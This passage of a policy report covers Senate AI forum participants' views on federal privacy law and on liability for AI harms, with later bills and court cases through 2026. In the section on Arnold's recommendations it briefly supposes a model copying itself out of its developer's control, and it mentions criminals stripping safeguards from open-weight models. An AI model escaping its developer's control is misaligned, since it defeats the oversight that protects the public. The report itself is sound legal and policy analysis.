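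Schumer told reporters that the whole panel agreed on the need for national privacy rules. At least seven of the sixteen participants supported a comprehensive national law in their written statements. The table compares them with four others who made narrower requests.

| Participant | National privacy law | State privacy laws | Collection and use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Yes | No position | Only what the product or service needs |
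| Lewis | Yes, like the ADPPA | No position | Data minimisation |
| Surman | Yes, like the ADPPA | No position | Lean data practices and informed consent |
| Robinson | Yes, the ADPPA | No position | No separate proposal |
| Castro | Yes | Override them | Right to opt out |
| Ingis | Yes | Override them | No "broad restrictions" |
| Shapiro | Yes | Override them, with no state additions | No specific limit |
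| Nkonde | Parts of the ADPPA as a model | No position | Data minimisation and permission |
| Appelbaum | No request | No position | Data minimisation |
| Evans | No request | No position | Disclosure to users |
| Match Group | "Reasonable legislation" on AI products | No position | No specific limit |

Schumer's account is therefore plausible for the general idea of national rules, but it leaves out the disagreement about their content. The panel may have been less divided over preemption than it appears from the table. Lewis, Surman and Robinson did not discuss preemption, but they supported a bill that would have overridden most state laws, so they could presumably accept it in return for strong federal protections. None of the eleven said whether a privacy law should let individuals sue companies that break it, a question that had helped to hold up the ADPPA.

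Schumer said that nobody could point to a suitable bill, but four participants had named one in their statements, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which was no longer before Congress.

### Federal privacy bills since 2024

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's May 2024 roadmap supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" that would address data minimisation, consumer rights, consent and data brokers (companies that trade in personal information). It did not mention preemption, private lawsuits or discrimination in that passage, so Jain and Shapiro could both have supported it. The roadmap also encouraged research into privacy-enhancing technologies, as Surman and Castro had asked. Lewis's organisation, Public Knowledge, complained that the roadmap played down or omitted "key public interest values". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said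 that it acknowledged the risks to privacy but did not propose adequate protection for civil rights.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act, a successor to the ADPPA. It combined data minimisation, preemption and a right to sue. In June, House negotiators removed its civil rights provisions, and civil rights groups turned against it. Republican leaders in the House opposed it too, partly because of the right to sue, and the committee cancelled a planned vote.

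Miller (2024), in *Transcript*, described the bill as "seemingly squashed" by July, when Cantwell held a hearing on privacy and AI. Mozilla repeated its call for a federal law at the hearing, but the bill expired when that Congress ended.

Congress did pass some narrower measures. In April 2024 it barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, a trade that Jain had warned about. A 2025 law made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent, much as Castro had recommended.

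House Republicans made the next attempt at a general law with the SECURE Data Act, which had a subcommittee hearing in June 2026. According to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), supporters wanted one national standard because 22 states now had privacy laws, while critics said the bill would weaken the stronger state laws. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported that opponents also called it a weak framework that favoured companies over consumers. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) shows that lawmakers were also still arguing about consent.

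The dispute over state laws affected all three bills, and the right to sue caused trouble for the first two. The loss of civil rights protections was a separate problem in 2024. The roadmap had given no guidance on any of these points. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), published by Captain Compliance, a company that sells compliance services, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September.

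Lawmakers made more progress on protecting children online. In June 2026, House members from both parties announced an agreement on an internet safety bill with provisions on privacy and data brokers, which they had to revise to address Democratic concerns about state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). In August, the Senate Commerce Committee took up several technology bills, but civil rights groups called the session a "missed opportunity" in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026). On September 1, a House subcommittee put off a proposed social media ban for children and instead advanced a Republican bill on parental consent and children's data, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

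## Who should pay when AI causes harm

Privacy law sets rules in advance for what companies may do with data, while liability law mostly applies afterwards, when an injured person asks a court for money. Castro said the two purposes of liability law are to compensate victims and to give businesses a reason to prevent harm by making them bear the cost of the harm they cause.

American courts decide most injury claims under state law. Under negligence, the injured person has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judges sometimes decide whether a company took reasonable care by asking if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a few very dangerous activities, such as blasting.

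Product liability covers defective goods. It is strict when the defect comes from manufacturing. When a plaintiff claims the design itself was unsafe, most courts ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test.

In simple economic models, negligence and strict liability both lead a company to take precautions that are worth their cost. When an accident happens anyway, the victim bears the loss under negligence, while under strict liability the company bears it and so will probably charge more or sell less. Strict liability also means the victim doesn't have to prove what a careful company would have done, which is hard when safety practices are still changing.

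### Arnold's recommendations

The most detailed proposals came from Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group now called the Institute for Law and AI. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate*, Arnold (2023) accepted that existing law would work well in some respects and already punishes people who deliberately use AI to hurt others. Jain added that civil rights laws, the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and lawsuits for fraud and defamation all still apply when AI is involved.

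Arnold thought the law would do worse in four areas, beginning with malicious misuse. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter someone who knows he is committing a crime, and he may have no money to pay his victims. The developer may have the money, but a court could decide that the criminal's act broke the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. Arnold wanted developers and some deployers to be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Congress has already imposed strict liability for releases of hazardous chemicals. He also wanted developers to be required to test for capabilities that criminals could misuse, and to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

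Strict liability is limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. A start-up liable for an epidemic would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. Congress requires nuclear power plants to carry insurance partly for this reason, but Arnold did not propose the same for AI.

The next problem was unexpected behaviour, because courts may treat a harm as unforeseeable and hold nobody liable if nobody knew that a model could cause it. Arnold recommended that developers test for new capabilities, monitor models after release, report harm, and fix or withdraw models that remain dangerous. Developers would have to do more before release if the harm would be hard to undo, as with damage to the financial system, and focus more on finding it quickly if they could contain and repair it.

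Arnold also wanted strict liability when a model acts without human oversight, for example by copying itself out of its developer's control, and argued that "the model did it" should not be a defence. The proposal was fairly speculative in 2023, but companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. California has adopted part of the idea. Since January 2026, its law has barred people who develop, modify or use AI from raising the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

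The value of a duty to test depends on the quality of the tests. In *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation*, Lipton (2023), of the medical AI company Abridge, complained that red teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, was "more a 'vibe' than a concrete practice". He also thought popular methods for explaining a model's decisions were unreliable and often contradicted one another. To address such problems, Arnold proposed letting an expert agency update the duties as methods improved.

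Arnold's third concern was that the wrong businesses would pay. A victim is likely to sue the small company that offered a product, even if the large developer behind it could have prevented the harm more easily. Joint and several liability would let the victim recover the full amount from any responsible company. If a court found a developer 30 per cent responsible for a $1 million injury and a bankrupt deployer 70 per cent responsible, the victim could collect the whole $1 million from the developer. The developer would then have to try to recover $700,000 from the deployer.

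Arnold would also limit contracts that make smaller businesses cover a powerful developer's legal costs, and would have Congress declare that AI systems are products. The European Union has since adopted a product liability law that covers software, including AI, for products sold from December 9, 2026.

The last worry was that federal law would block claims over harm caused by AI. Arnold asked Congress to state in any AI law that the law does not override state remedies, and to make clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI.

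### Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot

Section 230 took up much of the forum's discussion of liability, according to Miller, and many participants argued that it should not apply to generative AI. Its liability shield covers content that other people supply, such as a Facebook user's post, but does not protect anyone who helped create the content, even in part.

Arnold thought the most sensible reading was that a generative model creates content. Lewis also wrote that Section 230 does not protect what generative AI produces. Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested something similar in February 2023, during a Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations, but the court did not decide the point.

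Castro compared generative AI with a search engine, because both respond to a user's request with results based on other people's information. Section 230 protects search engines when a snippet from somebody else's website is defamatory, and he feared that those using generative AI would face many expensive lawsuits. But he acknowledged that many legal observers thought Section 230 did not apply to generative AI, so he asked Congress to amend it. He and Arnold disagreed mainly about what the law should be.

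His comparison works well when an AI system accurately repeats a web page, but badly when the system makes something up, because no website published the false claim and the victim has nobody else to sue. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google, alleging that its AI search summaries contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Congress could protect AI companies from liability for accurate quotation without protecting them from liability for claims their systems make up.

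Trial lawyers took the opposite position from Castro. The American Association for Justice wanted Congress to deny AI companies any Section 230 immunity, and Lipsen (2023) told its members in *Washington Update* that it supported legislation on the subject. Shapiro, of the Consumer Technology Association, praised Section 230 for helping American companies flourish and wanted Congress to protect AI innovators from "frivolous and unfounded lawsuits". Both groups have a financial interest, since trial lawyers earn fees from lawsuits and Shapiro's members have to defend against them.

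### Dividing liability along the chain

Jain listed four businesses that might be involved in a chatbot. One compiles the training data, another trains the model, a third builds an application on it, and a fourth offers the application to the public. He told Miller that most participants thought liability should fall on whoever was best placed to take reasonable steps to avoid the harm.

Despite this agreement, participants disagreed about who that was. Castro would focus on deployers, which he called operators. He argued that the developer of a language model cannot foresee every use of it, while a company that turns it into a health service knows its own customers. He proposed heavier penalties for careless deployers than for those who had acted responsibly.

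Surman (2023), in *Written Submission*, was sceptical of rules that apply only to the final product. Some faults, such as bias or a tendency to state falsehoods, come from the original model, and its developer can usually correct them more easily than a customer can. Other risks arise only from a particular use. He therefore wanted to spread liability along the whole chain. Castro's argument is strong for a customer service chatbot that misstates a shop's refund policy, but much weaker for a defect that appears in every product built on the same model.

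Lewis said developers and deployers should be responsible, and wanted Congress to give judges guidelines for deciding which of them is liable. Users would be responsible for their own malicious or careless acts, but not for faults in a system they could not inspect. The American Association for Justice agreed that both developers and deployers should be liable. For example, an employer that lets AI decide whom to fire should not be able to avoid liability by blaming the software.

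However, the association was wary of moving every case into product liability. It wrote that technology companies wanted to treat all driverless car crashes as product liability cases, which would make it much harder for victims to win. Arnold's proposal to declare AI a product would therefore help victims most if they could still bring ordinary negligence claims.

Victims also have to find out what happened. Jain pointed out that they may not know that a company used AI. In *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*, Sitaraman (2023), a law professor at Vanderbilt University, made a proposal that would help with this, although he did not discuss liability rules. Applications could be required to register with the model or cloud service they use, so that investigators could trace a dangerous fault.

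He was mainly concerned that a few companies controlled the chips, cloud computing and models that others depended on. He wanted Congress to regulate cloud and model companies somewhat like electricity utilities, with rules on equal access and, in some cases, limits on owning businesses that compete with their customers. This supports Arnold's point about contracts, because a small company with few suppliers has little power to refuse a developer's terms.

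### Regulators, courts and rules for each use

Lewis wanted to begin with existing law and create new rules only where it fell short. He thought copyright law, for instance, could already deal with many disputes about AI. But he also proposed an expert agency for digital platforms, with authority over AI. It would support audits, give researchers access to data, keep best practices up to date and help other agencies use their existing powers. It could also create safe harbours, which protect companies that follow approved practices from some lawsuits.

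The American Association for Justice doubted that regulators could do enough, because they have limited resources, their priorities change with each administration, and large technology companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. The association wanted Congress to guarantee people the right to sue, preserve state laws, and ban contracts that force customers into private arbitration or stop them from joining class actions. Without that ban, a new right to sue could be almost useless, because most people accept these contracts without reading them.

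Shapiro's association also favoured safe harbours, but would let companies qualify by certifying their own compliance with an accepted standard. That gives victims much less assurance than Lewis's version, in which a public agency would decide when protection was appropriate. Ingis warned that liability could discourage innovation. Nkonde pointed to accountability bills already before Congress as models for new legislation.

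Lipton thought a single rule for all AI would be either too vague or wasteful, and wanted rules for particular uses in particular industries. If a medical chatbot diagnosed patients and changed their treatment without a doctor, he thought all liability should fall on the businesses that developed and deployed it. If a doctor consulted the chatbot but made the final decision, he thought that would be hard to distinguish from using Google. By his reasoning, who pays should depend partly on how much control a person kept.

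His examples don't include a patient who consults a chatbot without a doctor. She decides whether to follow its advice, but she lacks a doctor's training and may be using the chatbot because she can't judge the answer. Her freedom to ignore the advice seems a poor reason to excuse the company from liability.

### Open models

Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Arnold warned that criminals could remove safeguards from such a model and that its developer could never recall it. One option was to make developers strictly liable when criminals misuse stolen or openly published weights.

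If the liability rule covered only stolen weights, a company could avoid liability by publishing its weights. But covering published weights too could discourage useful open research. Arnold suggested limiting the rule to the largest developers or letting companies apply for a safe harbour and, at a minimum, requiring leading developers to protect their weights properly.

Surman argued that open models help outsiders find faults and work out who caused them. He wanted a proportionate rule that treated a small non-profit differently from a large company releasing models as part of its business strategy. He opposed restrictive licensing because he thought it would protect the biggest companies from competition. Sitaraman thought licences might be justified for some models. Jain told Miller that closed models carried risks too, and that senators should ask what counts as responsible release.

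### An illustration: a health chatbot

Surman asked who should pay if a company adapted a leading laboratory's model into a mental health chatbot that gave harmful advice. The following variation and its figures are invented. A company downloads an open model, trains it further on medical texts and offers it to the public as a chatbot. The chatbot tells a man with kidney disease that he can safely take a common painkiller every day. He follows the advice and suffers permanent harm valued at $5 million.

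Suppose proper testing would have cost the company $100,000 and reduced the chance of such an injury from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Testing would have prevented an expected loss of $300,000, which is 6 per cent of $5 million. Because that is more than the cost of testing, a court would probably find the company negligent if it had skipped it. If the company had tested properly and the injury happened anyway, the man would bear the loss.

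Strict liability would make the company pay in both cases. It would still test, because testing costs less than the damages it could expect to avoid. But it would also have to allow for $200,000 in expected damages from the remaining 4 per cent risk. If it expected to earn only $250,000 before paying for testing and damages, it would keep the chatbot off the market. That might protect patients, or it might deny something useful to people who cannot afford a doctor.

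The man could also sue the original developer. To prove negligence, he would have to show that the developer had been careless, perhaps by ignoring evidence that the model gave dangerous advice about drugs, and that the company's changes had not broken the causal link. Arnold's proposals for strict liability would probably not help him, because they cover weapons, infrastructure, misuse and models acting on their own.

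| Rule | Who would probably pay | Likely effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company if it skipped reasonable testing, and the developer too if it was careless; otherwise the user bears the loss | Both take the precautions they expect a court to require |
| Strict liability for the company | The company, however careful it was | The company tests, and may raise its price or withdraw the product |
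| Joint and several liability | Either business for the full amount, if both are legally responsible | A rich developer may restrict who can adapt its model |
| Section 230 protection | The user bears the loss | Neither business has much legal reason to test, though both may worry about their reputations |

The last row applies if a court or Congress extends Section 230 to the chatbot's advice. Castro's amendment might do this, because the company could argue that the model had produced the advice from other people's medical writing. Shielding the company in this way would undermine his proposal to hold careless deployers liable, and he did not explain in his statement how to reconcile the two.

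### What Congress did next

In its roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked committees to consider liability standards for users as well as companies, citing the "varying degrees of autonomy in AI products". The passage did not mention Section 230, which had dominated the discussion. The group also asked committees to study the differences between open and closed models, including the options in between, much as Surman and Jain had wanted.

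Arnold pointed senators to the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in June 2023. It would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired in January 2025.

Two Senate bills from 2025 took very different approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects under federal law, as Arnold had recommended. It would count a business that substantially modifies a system as a developer, so the health chatbot company could not simply blame the original model. The RISE Act, from the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals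 such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish technical information. This protection resembles Lipton's distinction but would not cover a company whose chatbot advises patients directly.

The disagreement continued in March 2026, when the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. This conflicts with Arnold's advice to preserve state remedies. The same month, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers and repeal Section 230.

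### What courts have decided

Courts have applied older law to AI. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal found the company negligent.

The American Association for Justice had cited a complaint that Workday's software discriminated against job applicants. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed, finding that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. The judge did not rule on whether Workday had discriminated.

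OpenAI won a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it, and the judge found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had been harmed. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Warnings might help the health chatbot company less, because it would be inviting people to rely on its advice.

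The most important early ruling for victims came that same month in Florida. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The judge allowed product liability claims over the app's design and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged component supplier, which showed that claims could extend beyond the company running the chatbot. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided whether either was liable. Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI had relied on Section 230 in these rulings, so the judges did not decide whether it protects a chatbot.
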